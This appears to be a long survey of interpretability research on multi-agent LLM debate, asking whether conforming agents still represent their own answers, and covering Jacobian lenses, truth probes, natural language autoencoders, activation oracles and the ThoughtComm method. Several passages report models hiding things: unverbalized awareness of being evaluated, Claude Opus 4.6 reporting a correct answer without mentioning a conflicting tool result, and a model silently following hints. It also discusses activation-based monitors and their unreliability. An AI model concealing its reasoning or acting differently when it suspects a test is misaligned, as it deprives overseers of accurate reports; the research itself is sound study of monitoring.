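In the main test, the agent's first answer stayed in the transcript, so an agent could have read "Madrid" and inferred Spain from it rather than retained it. To rule this out, Ni and Zou replaced the first answer with a note that the agent had submitted one. Agents that gave in still represented the bridge in all four models, including Llama. They did so even when they had not answered before the peers spoke, with scores between 0.21 and 0.50.

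The model can therefore compute the bridge from the question while it prepares to state the majority's answer, without carrying it over from an earlier position. An earlier answer can still contribute. On questions where Qwen3.5-4B gave in whether its earlier answer was shown or hidden, hiding that answer lowered the score by 0.44. For Llama, hiding it raised the score by 0.23.

The effect on behaviour was larger. Qwen3.5-4B gave in on 8 percent of questions when it could see its earlier answer and on 89 percent when it couldn't, although the peers said the same thing in both cases. Qian's debates fit this pattern, since agents could always see their first answers and seldom changed them. Llama doesn't fit it, because it gave in less often when its answer was hidden. Stated agreement among copies of the small Qwen model may therefore reflect how the system keeps its transcript more than how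 strong the arguments are.

### Why a low score proves little

The readout might not be evidence of dissent. The question is always in view, so perhaps any model that reads about the country where the Sagrada Familia is located represents Spain, whatever it thinks of the answer. In a relevant control, Ni and Zou had a coordinator order every agent to state a given wrong answer regardless of what it believed, and almost all complied.

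| Model | Bridge score, answering alone | Bridge score, ordered to state a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.73 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.63 | 0.04 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.79 | 0.01 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 | 0.00 |

The agents could see the question in both cases, so reading it is not enough to produce a high score. A likely explanation is that an agent told what to say doesn't need to work out its own answer. When the bridge does show up in an agent that gave in, it suggests that the agent was still taking the first step towards the correct answer.

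The same control shows that a positive score is informative, but a near-zero score is not evidence that an agent has dropped its premise. The agents had just answered correctly, and an order gave them no reason to think they had been wrong, yet three of the four models scored close to zero. Llama's score of 0.03 might suggest that its peers had persuaded it, but under the same pressure it scored 0.25 when its earlier answer was hidden. Even mentioning another bridge can lower the score. In Qwen3.6-27B, this reduced it from 0.50 to 0.19, although the answer did not change.

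The lens can also miss things. It names only single tokens, and Gurnee and colleagues warn that a concept without a one-token name may not show up clearly. They also found that models carry out some practised tasks without relying on the representations that the lens reads. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used the lens to look for unspoken signs that a model was aware of being evaluated, and the results depended on which words were searched for. On a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the median result across four sets of prompts was 0.53 with one list of words and 0.72 with a longer one.

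When two agents, A and B, have to settle a question, A has a reason to ask again if B writes "Rome" but a lens still finds Spain in B's activations. If the lens finds nothing, A has learned very little and can't conclude that they now agree.

An agent with a positive reading may still have changed its mind. Peers who state only a final answer don't reveal which step they dispute, so the agent might still represent the right city as someone's birthplace but now accept the wrong country for that city. Ni and Zou call agents with a positive reading silent dissenters, and say that "dissent" refers to the represented premise.

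### Can the premise bring the answer back?

If the bridge still plays a part in the agent's reasoning, strengthening it might restore the original answer. Ni and Zou tested this on agents that had given in. At one layer, just before the answer began, they added a vector to the activations in the direction that the Jacobian lens associates with the original bridge. They counted a success if the first token of the original answer became the most likely next token, for example, if adding "Spain" brought back "Madrid".

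| Model | Original bridge added | Control bridge added | Random direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 41% | 8% | 6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 19% | 9% | 5% |

In Gemma, the original bridge restored at most 4 percent of answers, no more than the control did, and in Llama it restored none. The method worked in all four models, since adding the direction of the original answer brought that answer back in 66 to 98 percent of cases. But Ni and Zou picked the most effective strength after seeing the results. The evidence is good for the smaller Qwen model but only suggestive for Qwen3.6-27B, where the confidence intervals for the original and control bridges touch.

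A success shows that the model can still get from Spain to Madrid when pushed towards Spain, but not that the fainter trace of Spain already present was affecting what the agent wrote. Gemma's failure doesn't show that its bridge was unused either, because the model may use the bridge in a way that a push along one direction at one position doesn't affect.

Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, tried the opposite operation on the Italian model Minerva-7B. They gave it prompts that assumed a falsehood, and examined cases where the model went along with it although the lens still found the true entity. Removing the falsehood's direction restored the correct answer in 11 of 25 cases, while removing a random direction restored it in none. In such cases the correct answer was available, but the falsehood kept the model from stating it.

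Other information can be read from a model's activations but has little influence on its answers. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) asked models to check proposed solutions to logic problems and, separately, to solve the problems while seeing a proposed solution. Models adopted 93 to 100 percent of the wrong proposals that they had correctly rejected when checking them. In Llama, the researchers could read the model's judgment of the proposal from its activations, but strengthening or weakening that signal hardly changed the answer, though the same intervention changed Gemma's answers. Finding the same premise in two agents built on different models would therefore not guarantee that it affects what both agents do.

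### Would counting activations instead of votes help?

If agents state the majority's answer while still representing their own, a group might do better by taking its vote from their activations. Ni and Zou let three copies of each model freely debate up to 400 facts. They defined each agent's "latent vote" as the candidate answer that the Jacobian lens ranked highest, and compared the most common latent vote with the most common stated answer.

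In the first round after the agents saw each other's answers, stated votes were 2 to 8 percentage points more accurate than latent votes in every model. In three of the models, they stayed at least as accurate in later rounds. But in Qwen3.6-27B, the accuracy of stated votes fell to 30 percent and then rose to 44 percent, while that of latent votes stayed at 66 to 69 percent. Most of the agents that had been right switched to answers that no peer had given, so conformity did not cause the drop. Ni and Zou could not explain it.

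These votes depend on reading answers from activations, which had already proved unreliable in the multiple-choice experiment. The result is therefore stronger evidence against polling activations this way than against reading premises from them. A system might still use activations more modestly, by asking an agent for its reasons when its stated answer conflicts with them.

### Scripted peers and real ones

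The scripted peers in Ni and Zou's experiment repeated one sentence and never gave a reason, whereas real agents argue. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) studied debates between three copies of a model and found that the reasoning in a message influenced its reader more than the bare answer did. Agents that give in after reading an argument may therefore keep less of their original view than Ni and Zou's agents did.

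Batra and colleagues also stopped agents that were about to change their answers, after they had read their peers' messages but before they had written any reasoning, and made them answer immediately. In Qwen3.5-9B, 65 percent of these forced answers matched the agent's final answer, compared with 22 percent when agents reconsidered alone. So peers often change an agent's answer before it writes anything, and a monitor could look for a conflicting premise at that point. In the remaining cases, the answer was still open, so a reading taken that early might not describe the agent's final view. Ni and Zou's agents completed a statement in at most 12 tokens, without writing any reasoning first.

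The free debates give a small test with real peers. Only Llama had enough cases to test, with 29 agents that switched from the right answer to a peer's wrong one on facts the model knew. Their bridge score was 0.20, about the same as for agents that held out against a wrong peer, and well above Llama's 0.03 with scripted peers. The trace may fade in longer exchanges. Among 49 Qwen3.5-4B agents that gave in to scripted peers in every round, the score fell from 0.86 in the first round to 0.54 in the third.

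These findings all concern facts that a model demonstrably knows, where the bridge is a country, city or university that the lens can find when the agent answers alone. Agents planning a trip or a budget rarely disagree about anything so easy to name. To learn whether an agent still thinks the train is the better choice, a researcher would first have to decide which words to look for, and would have no correct answer to check the reading against.

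## When does a reading of activations count as a reading of belief?

Suppose B gives in during an argument about how to get to the airport and writes "The car, then," but a readout still finds the train's punctuality in B's activations. B might believe the train is more punctual than the car. It might instead be keeping track of what the two agents argued about, or remembering a claim it now rejects. A lens could rank the same words highly in all three cases.

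*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for when a representation is enough like a belief to treat as one. Researchers can learn which of two events a person thinks is more likely by offering a dollar if the first happens or a dollar if the second does, and seeing which bet the person takes. A language model can't receive the dollar and may not care about it. But researchers can inspect and alter its activations, so Herrmann and Levinstein look there for a representation that sorts claims into true and false and that the model uses to choose what to write. They leave open whether any model has one.

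### Four criteria, applied to one claim

Let $p$ be the claim that the train is more punctual than the car.

| Criterion | What it requires | A test for $p$ |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The readout is mostly right about claims on which the model should have true beliefs | It gives the right verdict on settled facts, including facts about trains and traffic |
| Coherence | Its verdicts fit together logically and survive rewording | If it marks $p$ as true, it marks "the car is less punctual than the train" as true and "the train is not more punctual than the car" as false |
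| Uniformity | The same way of decoding works across subjects | A probe that researchers trained on capital cities also works on transport |
| Use | The model relies on the representation, in a role appropriate for belief, when it decides what to write | Pushing the representation towards "false" makes B less likely to recommend the train to someone who can't afford to be late |

All four criteria come in degrees. Accuracy matters because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why a model performs well. A researcher can test it only on settled facts, which excludes claims such as "most people won't benefit from taking multi-vitamins". In any list of settled facts, truth also tends to correlate with other properties, such as being easy to check online or being what most Westerners believe, so a probe could get every item right by tracking one of these instead of truth.

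Coherence is easier to test because the researcher doesn't need to know the answer. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd or even, but a coherent readout can't accept both. Coherence is therefore useful for disputes like the one about the airport. However, other people's opinions are usually coherent too. If A thinks the car is more punctual, a probe that tracks A's opinion will reject $p$, accept its negation and pass the test, even though it doesn't measure B's own view.

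If a model represented truth uniformly across subjects, a researcher could train a probe on statements about capitals and trust it on statements about trains. A model that represented truth differently for each subject would still have beliefs in some sense, but researchers would not know where to find them in a new domain.

Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate use with a hypothetical model advising someone who is about to go out in the rain and could take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. A researcher shifts the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that it was using the representation as a belief.

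These criteria apply to beliefs at one moment. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether a belief must also stay fairly stable during a conversation. Two agents who want to build on $p$ would need that stability, because a reading taken before A's next message may be out of date afterward.

### Decodable, used and treated as true

B's activations can contain decodable information that B doesn't use, as Kawada and Kellis found with Llama. Text about the train's punctuality would probably make that topic easy to detect, even if the text says the train is always late.

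B can also use information without treating it as true. To reply to A, B has to represent A's opinion that the car is more punctual. If a researcher erased this representation, B's reply would probably change, even though B never shared the opinion. The same is true of a claim that B accepts only for the sake of argument.

So a representation counts as a belief only if changing it alters the output in the way a change of belief would. This is easy to judge for grammar. If a researcher edits the representation of "People" from plural to singular, the model should predict "is" next instead of "are". Belief is harder to judge because its effects depend on what else the model is doing. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that true beliefs help both a truthful model and a deceptive one, but the two will write different things. A researcher could apply the same intervention when B is asked to book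 the journey, estimate the arrival time and summarise A's position. If only the summary changes, the representation probably records what A thinks.

### Truth probes

Researchers train truth probes on activations from sentences they have labelled true or false. Azaria and Mitchell reported high accuracy with this method in 2023. Levinstein and Herrmann then noticed that the sentences contained no negations. When they tested the probes on negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent, where guessing would give about 50. Training the probes on other negated sentences did not solve the problem.

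In 2022 Burns and colleagues tried to avoid labels altogether by training for coherence. Their probe assigns a probability $P$ to a claim and to its negation, and training minimises

$$\big[P(p) - (1 - P(\neg p))\big]^2 + \min\{P(p),\,P(\neg p)\}^2.$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is small only if one of them is close to zero, which stops the probe from outputting 1/2 every time. Neither term depends on which sentence is true, so any property that holds of exactly one of the two sentences can make both terms small, including "A agrees with this". Levinstein and Herrmann found that this method also failed when they rephrased sentences with negations.

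Marks and Tegmark (2023) also tested use, by altering the activations that seemed to encode truth and checking whether the model became less likely to label a true statement "true". But the direction that marked truth for positive statements about cities sometimes differed from the direction for negative statements, which is weak evidence against uniformity.

These experiments are old, but newer probes can be ambiguous in a similar way. Joswin and colleagues trained their probes on cases where the correct letter was usually also the letter the model was about to write. When the probes' readings followed the physician's wrong hint, this could therefore mean that the model's belief had changed, or only that it was about to write a different letter.

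### Lenses

A lens returns words rather than claims, so the same output can fit several beliefs. If it ranks "late" highly in B's activations, B might represent that the train will be late, that it is never late, or that A is worried about being late. Ni and Zou reduced this problem by choosing questions in which an entity such as Spain had one obvious role. A word can also appear because someone mentioned it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives an example in which researchers told a model not to have a certain thought, and the lens showed "damn" when the model failed to suppress it.

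Anthropic asked an outside interpretability researcher to review this work publicly. The reviewer found the experiments that swapped unstated steps most convincing, but considered another explanation for them. The model might have a general direction for "Frenchness", so that swapping France for another country also swaps Paris for another capital. If so, swapping the capital directly should work about as well in the same layers. It worked less well in the original experiments, which suggests that the model uses the country as an intermediate step. But when the reviewer's team reproduced the lens on Qwen3.6-27B, one of the models Ni and Zou used, the two swaps worked about equally well on some prompts.

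The reviewer was less persuaded by experiments that removed words such as "fake" from a model's activations and then observed worse behaviour. Removing a word may just stop the model from writing it, which affects everything it writes next. The reviewer thought the lens was better at suggesting hypotheses than at confirming them. A reader's test on a Qwen model that silently followed hints also supports this view. The lens scored 0.746 at detecting the behaviour, and a classifier based on word frequencies in the transcript scored 0.690. This lead was smaller than the reader had required in advance.

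One attempt to use the Jacobian lens on smaller models failed. The logit lens was better at ranking the model's next word in all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and in 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. The Jacobian lens also did worse on words further ahead, its supposed strength. The smaller fitting sample, at most 150 passages instead of 1,000 prompts, probably doesn't explain the failure, because the original work found that even ten prompts were nearly enough. The failure may instead reflect that the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2 and that the tester looked for words the model would write, not for unstated steps. The result therefore doesn't refute findings on models many times larger, but researchers should check a lens on each model before relying on it.

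The same tester found that a useless lens can score well on rankings. A trimmed version of the Jacobian lens did best in 7 of the 11 layers, but across 60 prompts it put only nine different tokens first, all filler such as commas. Ni and Zou's control entity addresses part of this problem, because favouring common tokens would not make a lens rank Spain above Egypt.

### Descriptions in words

A method that writes sentences could in principle distinguish "the train is late" from "the train is never late". Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a model together. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation $h$ in place of a word and writes a description $z$. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises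 the average of

$$\|h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\|^2,$$

where $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ is the rebuilt activation. The reasoning is that a description can't support a good reconstruction unless it captures much of what the activation encodes. On a scale where 0 means always guessing the average activation and 1 means a perfect copy, the Claude versions reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Training rewards good reconstructions, whether or not the descriptions are true. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Such false claims were common, and their rate stayed roughly flat during training. Claims were more reliable when they concerned general themes rather than specific details, and when they recurred at neighbouring positions. But the researchers could establish these patterns only for claims about the text, because they had no way to check claims about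 what the model thought.

A reading of activations is stronger evidence of belief when other methods support it. Researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. Descriptions of its activations suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool and had relied on that answer. A separate method that traces which internal features affect an output supported this account, so there is evidence that the model used the answer as well as represented it.

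In the most direct test of whether a model uses what a reading describes, a user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the model's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number. The researchers edited the description of one activation to mention a penalty instead of a reward, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model then gave odd numbers more often, as it should if the edit changed a belief about the reward, and this worked better than adding a random vector. But the model's behaviour depended on small details of the set-up, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version.

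They also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected a test without saying so. They described 50 randomly chosen positions in each response and flagged the transcript if any description showed awareness of being evaluated. On 10 of 16 evaluations they flagged more than 5 percent of transcripts, and on seven of those the model never voiced the suspicion. More realistic prompts tended to lower the rate. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), such results show that some state tracks the difference between evaluation and deployment. That state might be a belief about being tested or a response to the style of the prompts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that a rate of 20 percent doesn't mean the model thinks it is being tested 20 percent of the time. On one evaluation, the method found less awareness than the model openly expressed.

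Descriptions of a model's activations can contain information that the model doesn't give when asked, even privately. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, had Qwen3-8B guess a blogger's age group, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. For almost all of 32 ways of asking, Qwen was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text itself. But this shows only that the information can be decoded from the activations. A model could represent a writer's style as typical of Korean speakers without having concluded that the writer is Korean.

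More training doesn't always help. All of Bazzani and Mossing's scores improved over the first 100 training steps, but the score for a book's period later declined even as reconstruction got better. Rewarding true claims and penalising false ones for a further 50 steps made descriptions more accurate, but doing this throughout training made them vague.

A verbalizer might also recover the text the model is reading and comment on that. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested verbalizers on models trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The descriptions named the word at 14 to 27 percent of positions. The verbalizers can't have copied it from the text, although they might have inferred it from the hints. Even if the descriptions are faithful, each one takes about 500 tokens, so describing every position in a long discussion would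 be impractical.

### Asking the activations a question

Researchers who care about one claim, such as whether B thinks the train is more punctual, might prefer to ask a decoder about it. Natural language decoders that answer open-ended questions about activations began with systems such as *LatentQA*. An activation oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model that receives both an activation and a question. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that the oracle is trained on questions with known answers, such as the content of a hidden instruction or the words just before the activation.

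Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewordings of a question shifted their oracles' scores by as much as 10 percent in either direction. The oracles also confidently invented answers. A question about the train gives the oracle a cue to build a plausible answer around, so a description that mentions the train unprompted is stronger evidence. For training data, researchers can label what a hidden instruction said, but they have no reliable labels for cases in which a model believes something other than what it writes. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) recommends oracles for complex open-ended questions, such as why a model backtracked, but says clear limitations remain.

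### Would the agent act differently if the claim were false?

If B recommends the train because it believes $p$, news of a strike should change its recommendation. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested whether reading activations helps to predict such effects. Predictors saw a transcript and judged whether an edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. None of the three activation-based tools tested improved predictions over the transcript alone, even after Claude Fable 5 spent a night optimising how to use them.

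The descriptions almost always mentioned both the feature that the edit targeted and the behaviour. But descriptions from natural language autoencoders stated that one caused the other in only 0.6 percent of the cases where the edit did change the behaviour. A description of B that mentioned punctuality and the train would also leave open whether one caused the other. Bazzani and Mossing tried to tell from descriptions whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Their results didn't improve after early training, and they suggest that activations may carry little information about what a model would have done otherwise.

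If B's context can be copied, an easier test is to run B again with a message about the strike and see whether it still picks the train. A switch wouldn't prove that B believes $p$, since B might switch because it expects A to object. But the test checks whether the claim affects the choice, which none of the readouts reliably shows.

### What does one agent think the other believes?

Common ground also requires B to have some idea of what A believes. In 2025 Nikhil Prakash and colleagues traced how a Llama model with 70 billion parameters tracks what characters believe in short stories. In each story, two characters each fill a container with a drink, sometimes without seeing what the other does, and the model has to answer a question about what one of them believes a container holds.

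The model stores markers that link each character to a container and its contents. When asked about a character's belief, the model uses these markers to look back and retrieve the right drink. If the story describes one character as able to see the other, the model forms another marker for who sees whom and uses it to update what the observer believes. The researchers tested this account by exchanging activations between stories and checking whether the answers changed as predicted, so their evidence bears on whether the model uses this information as well as whether it can be decoded.

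Such a readout could help distinguish Fred's position after Betty's separate emails from his position after she added that she had told Barney too. It would not cover the next level, what Barney thinks Fred knows, which the stories did not test. The model also read about the characters from the outside, whereas an agent in a discussion has to work out what its partner has seen while taking part.

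A monitor could also read the activations too early. The model retrieved a character's belief when a question called for it, so before then a monitor might find information about who saw what, but no conclusion about what anyone believed. A researcher would also have to train the probe on cases where A and B disagree, because if their views always matched in training, the researcher could not distinguish a probe for "A believes $p$" from a probe for "B believes $p$".

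### Are these tools good enough to rely on?

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic already runs monitors in production that are based on tools for translating activations into text, but that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Anthropic is developing them anyway, partly because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

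A production monitor can be useful even if it misses some cases and raises false alarms, because other safeguards operate alongside it and people can investigate what it flags. Confirming common ground is harder because a match between two readings would have to rule out a conflicting belief in either agent, and every kind of readout described here can miss what an agent represents or register a passing mention as a belief.

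## Can the content that agents share be identified from their activations?

Researchers use a probe or a lens to look for something they have already named, such as the train's punctuality, in one agent at a time. Zheng and colleagues try to find whatever two agents have in common without naming it first. They start from the agents' activations and infer the hidden factors that produced them, which they call "thoughts".

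### Shared and private factors

Let $Z$ be the list of factors in one round of a discussion. Let $H$ be the agents' activations, recorded at the last token each of them wrote and joined into one long list. The model is

$$H = f(Z),$$

where the researcher sees $H$ but knows neither $f$ nor $Z$.

The Jacobian of $f$, a table like the one behind the Jacobian lens, shows how strongly each factor (column) affects each activation (row). Zheng and colleagues keep only the pattern of nonzero entries:

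$$B_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \partial H_i/\partial Z_j \neq 0 \text{ for at least one value of } Z,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A factor belongs to an agent if it has a 1 in any of that agent's rows. If $Z_A$ and $Z_B$ are the factors that belong to agents A and B, the shared factors are $Z_A \cap Z_B$, and A's private factors are $Z_A \setminus Z_B$. In the airport example, where A picks a car and B picks a train, the pattern looks like this:

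| | Speed | Luggage | Punctuality |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's activations | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B's activations | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Speed is shared, luggage is private to A, and punctuality is private to B.

### What do the theorems guarantee?

Activations alone don't settle what the factors are. Someone could replace speed and luggage with "speed plus luggage" and "speed minus luggage", adjust $f$ to compensate, and fit the same data equally well. Zheng and colleagues rule out some of these mixtures with three conditions:

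- **Invertibility.** The function $f$ is smooth and loses no information, so different factors never produce the same activations.
- **Sufficient variation.** The effects of the factors on each activation vary enough across examples to reveal every dependency, and real dependencies don't cancel out everywhere.
- **Sparsity.** The recovered model has no more dependencies between factors and activations than the true one. This restricts the researcher's estimate, not the agents.

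Write $\hat Z$ for the recovered factors, numbered to match the true ones. The theorems then state:

1. If $Z_i$ is shared by A and B, and $Z_j$ belongs to only one of them, then $\partial Z_i/\partial \hat Z_j = 0$. No recovered private factor is mixed into a shared one.
2. If $Z_i$ is private to A, and $Z_j$ belongs to B, then $\partial Z_i/\partial \hat Z_j = 0$. Nothing that belongs to B is mixed into A's private factors.
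3. The recovered pattern equals the true one up to the order of its columns, $B(J_{\hat f}) = B(J_f)P$, where $P$ only reorders columns. The method therefore also recovers which agents have which factors.

The example shows how the proof of Theorem 1 works. Suppose the true speed factor depended partly on the recovered luggage factor. B's activations depend on speed, so they would also depend on recovered luggage, because sufficient variation rules out a cancellation. The recovered pattern would then have a 1 for luggage in B's row, where the true pattern has a 0. But the proof also shows that the recovered pattern contains every true dependency, and sparsity doesn't allow an extra one, so speed can't depend on recovered luggage.

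This argument separates the block of shared factors from the private ones, but it doesn't separate the shared factors from each other. Suppose both agents weigh speed and cost, and every activation that depends on one depends on the other. The method could then return "speed plus cost" and "speed minus cost", because both mixtures affect the same activations as the originals. In a follow-up paper, *Diverse Dictionary Learning*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) say that factors can stay entangled within a block. To recover each factor separately, they need an extra condition, which they call sufficient diversity. It is met, for example, if for each factor some group of activations has only that factor in common. This may not hold for language models, which tend to spread information over many activations that also carry other information. A third agent that responds to speed but not to cost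 can help, because the argument behind Theorem 1 then keeps cost out of the recovered speed factor.

Theorem 2 seems to need a further condition. Let $s$ be speed and $l$ be luggage, and suppose each agent has a single activation:

$$H_A = l + s + \tfrac{1}{3}s^3, \qquad H_B = s.$$

Now leave speed as it is, $\hat s = s$, but define a new luggage factor $\hat l = l + s$. The activations become

$$H_A = \hat l + \tfrac{1}{3}\hat s^3, \qquad H_B = \hat s.$$

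The new model fits perfectly. A still depends on both factors and B only on speed, so the new model has the same pattern and is just as sparse. The effects on $H_A$ also vary with $s$, as the theorem requires. Yet true luggage is $\hat l - \hat s$, so it depends on the recovered speed factor, which Theorem 2 rules out. Theorem 1 is unaffected, because the shared factor still contains only speed. But a system that used $\hat l$ would report that A cared more about luggage whenever speed became more important. Zheng and colleagues warn that this kind of mixing could lead someone to attribute a decision to the wrong cause.

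It is also hard to tell whether the conditions hold for real agents. *Diverse Dictionary Learning* notes that researchers can rarely verify the stronger assumptions that most methods of this type make. The weaker assumptions are also about $f$, which nobody can observe in a language model. Invertibility could easily fail. For example, if A considered the luggage early in its message, but the activations at its last token no longer carry that information, no method can recover it from them.

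### Dependence is not agreement

Even if the method correctly identifies speed as something A and B share, they may still disagree about it. In the original example, both care about speed but pick different vehicles, possibly because A thinks the car is faster and B thinks the train is.

A small model shows what happens in that case. Let $z_1$ be how much speed matters, $z_2$ how heavy the luggage is, and $z_3$ how much punctuality matters. Each agent has two activations, where positive numbers favour the car and negative numbers favour the train:

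$$H_A = (z_1,\; z_2), \qquad H_B = (-z_1,\; -z_3).$$

Each agent adds up its two numbers and takes the car if the total is positive. With $z = (3, 1, 1)$, A's total is 4 and B's is −4, so A takes the car and B the train. If the traveller is in more of a hurry and the shared factor $z_1$ rises to 5, the totals move further apart, to 6 and −6.

Zheng and colleagues measure agreement about a factor by counting the agents it belongs to:

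$$\alpha_j = \sum_k \mathbb{1}\big[Z_j \in Z_k\big],$$

where $k$ runs over the agents. Speed scores 2, the maximum for two agents, and it would score the same if B's first activation were $+z_1$. The example meets the conditions of Theorem 1, so better recovery of the factors wouldn't help. The count is of agents that respond to a factor, whichever way they respond.

The full Jacobian does contain the signs, which are $+1$ for A and $-1$ for B here. But the signs are comparable only because the example defines positive numbers as favouring the car for both agents. In two real models, a higher activation in A needn't favour the same choice as a higher activation in B. It would be easier to tell both agents that the traveller is in a hurry and see whether each one shifts towards the car or away from it, which doesn't require activations.

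A disagreement can also look like two unrelated private factors. Suppose A thinks the flight leaves in the morning, B thinks it leaves in the evening, and their views on such questions vary independently across many discussions. The model must then use a separate private factor for each agent's view, and nothing in the pattern shows that both views are about the same flight.

Factors that belong to both agents may come from the text they have read. All agents get the same question, so its topic, length or difficulty could affect every agent's activations and count as a shared thought. After the first round, they have also read each other's messages. If A mentions luggage and this changes B's activations at all, luggage belongs to B as well, even if B considers it irrelevant. To find out what a discussion added, a researcher would have to compare the agents that took part to agents that read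 the same question separately, much as the brain studies compared real pairs with pseudo-pairs.

The definition doesn't require both agents to respond to a factor in the current discussion, since an entry in $B$ is 1 if the factor has an effect for at least one value of $Z$. Agent B might ignore luggage except when someone is moving a piano, but luggage would still count as shared in a discussion where the traveller has only a handbag.

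A shared factor may therefore be closer to a shared topic than to a shared belief, but it can still be useful. If A and B both respond to speed but choose different vehicles, they have a good reason to compare their estimates of the journey time. Neither could treat "the car is faster" as common ground before making that comparison.

### From activations to a prefix

Zheng and colleagues turn the theory into a system called ThoughtComm, which works as follows in each round:

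1. It records the agents' activations, $H$.
2. An autoencoder, a network that compresses data and then rebuilds it, converts $H$ into recovered factors $\hat Z$.
3. For each agent, the system keeps only the factors that belong to it and weights them according to how many agents share them.
4. A second small network, the adapter, converts the result into one or more vectors of the same size as those that represent words.
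5. The system puts these vectors, called a prefix, in front of the agent's text, and the agent writes its next response. It can still read the other agents' messages.

The autoencoder's training minimises

$$\big\|H - \hat f(\hat Z)\big\|_2^2 + \big\|J_{\hat f}\big\|_1.$$

The first term is the error in rebuilding the activations. The second is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in the Jacobian, which encourages sparsity. The theorems instead refer to the number of nonzero entries, and they assume that the model matches the distribution of activations exactly. A trained network will have some error and many entries that are small but not zero, so someone has to choose a threshold below which an entry counts as no dependency, and that choice can change which factors count as shared.

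The prefix conveys only roughly who shares what. A factor's weight depends on how many agents share it, so in a group of three, A might receive a factor weighted for two agents without being told whether the other is B or C. The factor also has no label such as "speed", because the method recovers factors without names.

To train the adapter, Zheng and colleagues have the model write about a sentence with the prefix in place. They reward text that is fluent and close in meaning to what the model writes without the prefix. This teaches the adapter not to disrupt the agent's writing, but doesn't directly reward it for conveying another agent's view, so whether the agents use what they receive has to be tested separately.

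Many commercial models don't expose their activations. For these, Zheng and colleagues suggest replacing each agent's activations with an embedding of its response, a vector that summarises the text. The rest of the system could stay the same, but it would then work from what the agents said. If B wrote "The car, then," an embedding of those words would not reveal that B still preferred the train.

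### What did the experiments test?

Zheng and colleagues first tested the autoencoder on artificial data generated from known factors. With two observed variables and three groups of factors, one shared and two private, the autoencoder recovered all three groups. A version without the sparsity penalty failed to separate them. The problem with Theorem 2 did not show up in this test. In larger tests with 124 to 1,024 dimensions, the method recovered most individual factors, as measured by correlation with the true ones. The follow-up's tests used artificial data and images and left language models to future work.

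The experiments with language models used mathematics problems from two benchmarks, MATH and GSM8K. Three agents running on the same model debated each problem for two rounds. Zheng and colleagues trained the autoencoder and adapter on 500 examples and tested the system on another 500. They compared it with Multiagent Finetuning, a method that retrains the whole language model for debate.

| Model | MATH, finetuning | MATH, ThoughtComm | GSM8K, finetuning | GSM8K, ThoughtComm |
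|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 71.2% | 85.0% | 70.8% | 75.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 75.8% | 93.0% | 84.2% | 85.0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 60.2% | 74.6% | 82.2% | 84.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 39.7% | 45.6% | 69.2% | 68.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 72.4% | 82.8% | 76.8% | 80.8% |

ThoughtComm's gains over finetuning are large on MATH, especially given that it trains far fewer parameters. On GSM8K they are small, and Llama-3-8B did slightly worse. With 500 test problems, sampling error could plausibly explain any of the GSM8K differences. Zheng and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 19.06 percent over finetuning, but that figure covers only MATH. The average for GSM8K is about 2.9 percent.

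Consensus, meaning how often all three agents ended with the same answer, rose in nine of the ten comparisons. It fell only for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on MATH, from 82.9 to 80.7 percent, although accuracy rose by more than 10 points.

Consensus here means that the agents' stated final answers match. It doesn't measure whether their activations have anything in common, and it can be high when the agents are wrong. With finetuning, Qwen3-1.7B agents were unanimous on 95.8 percent of MATH problems but only 75.8 percent accurate, so all three gave the same wrong answer on at least about a fifth of the problems. With ThoughtComm, consensus was almost the same, at 95.9 percent, but accuracy was 93 percent.

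None of the language-model experiments tested whether a recovered factor represented anything specific, or whether the factors that the system classified as shared predicted agreement. The benchmark results are evidence that ThoughtComm helps agents solve problems, but they don't show that it does so by finding common ground.

### Do different models represent things alike?

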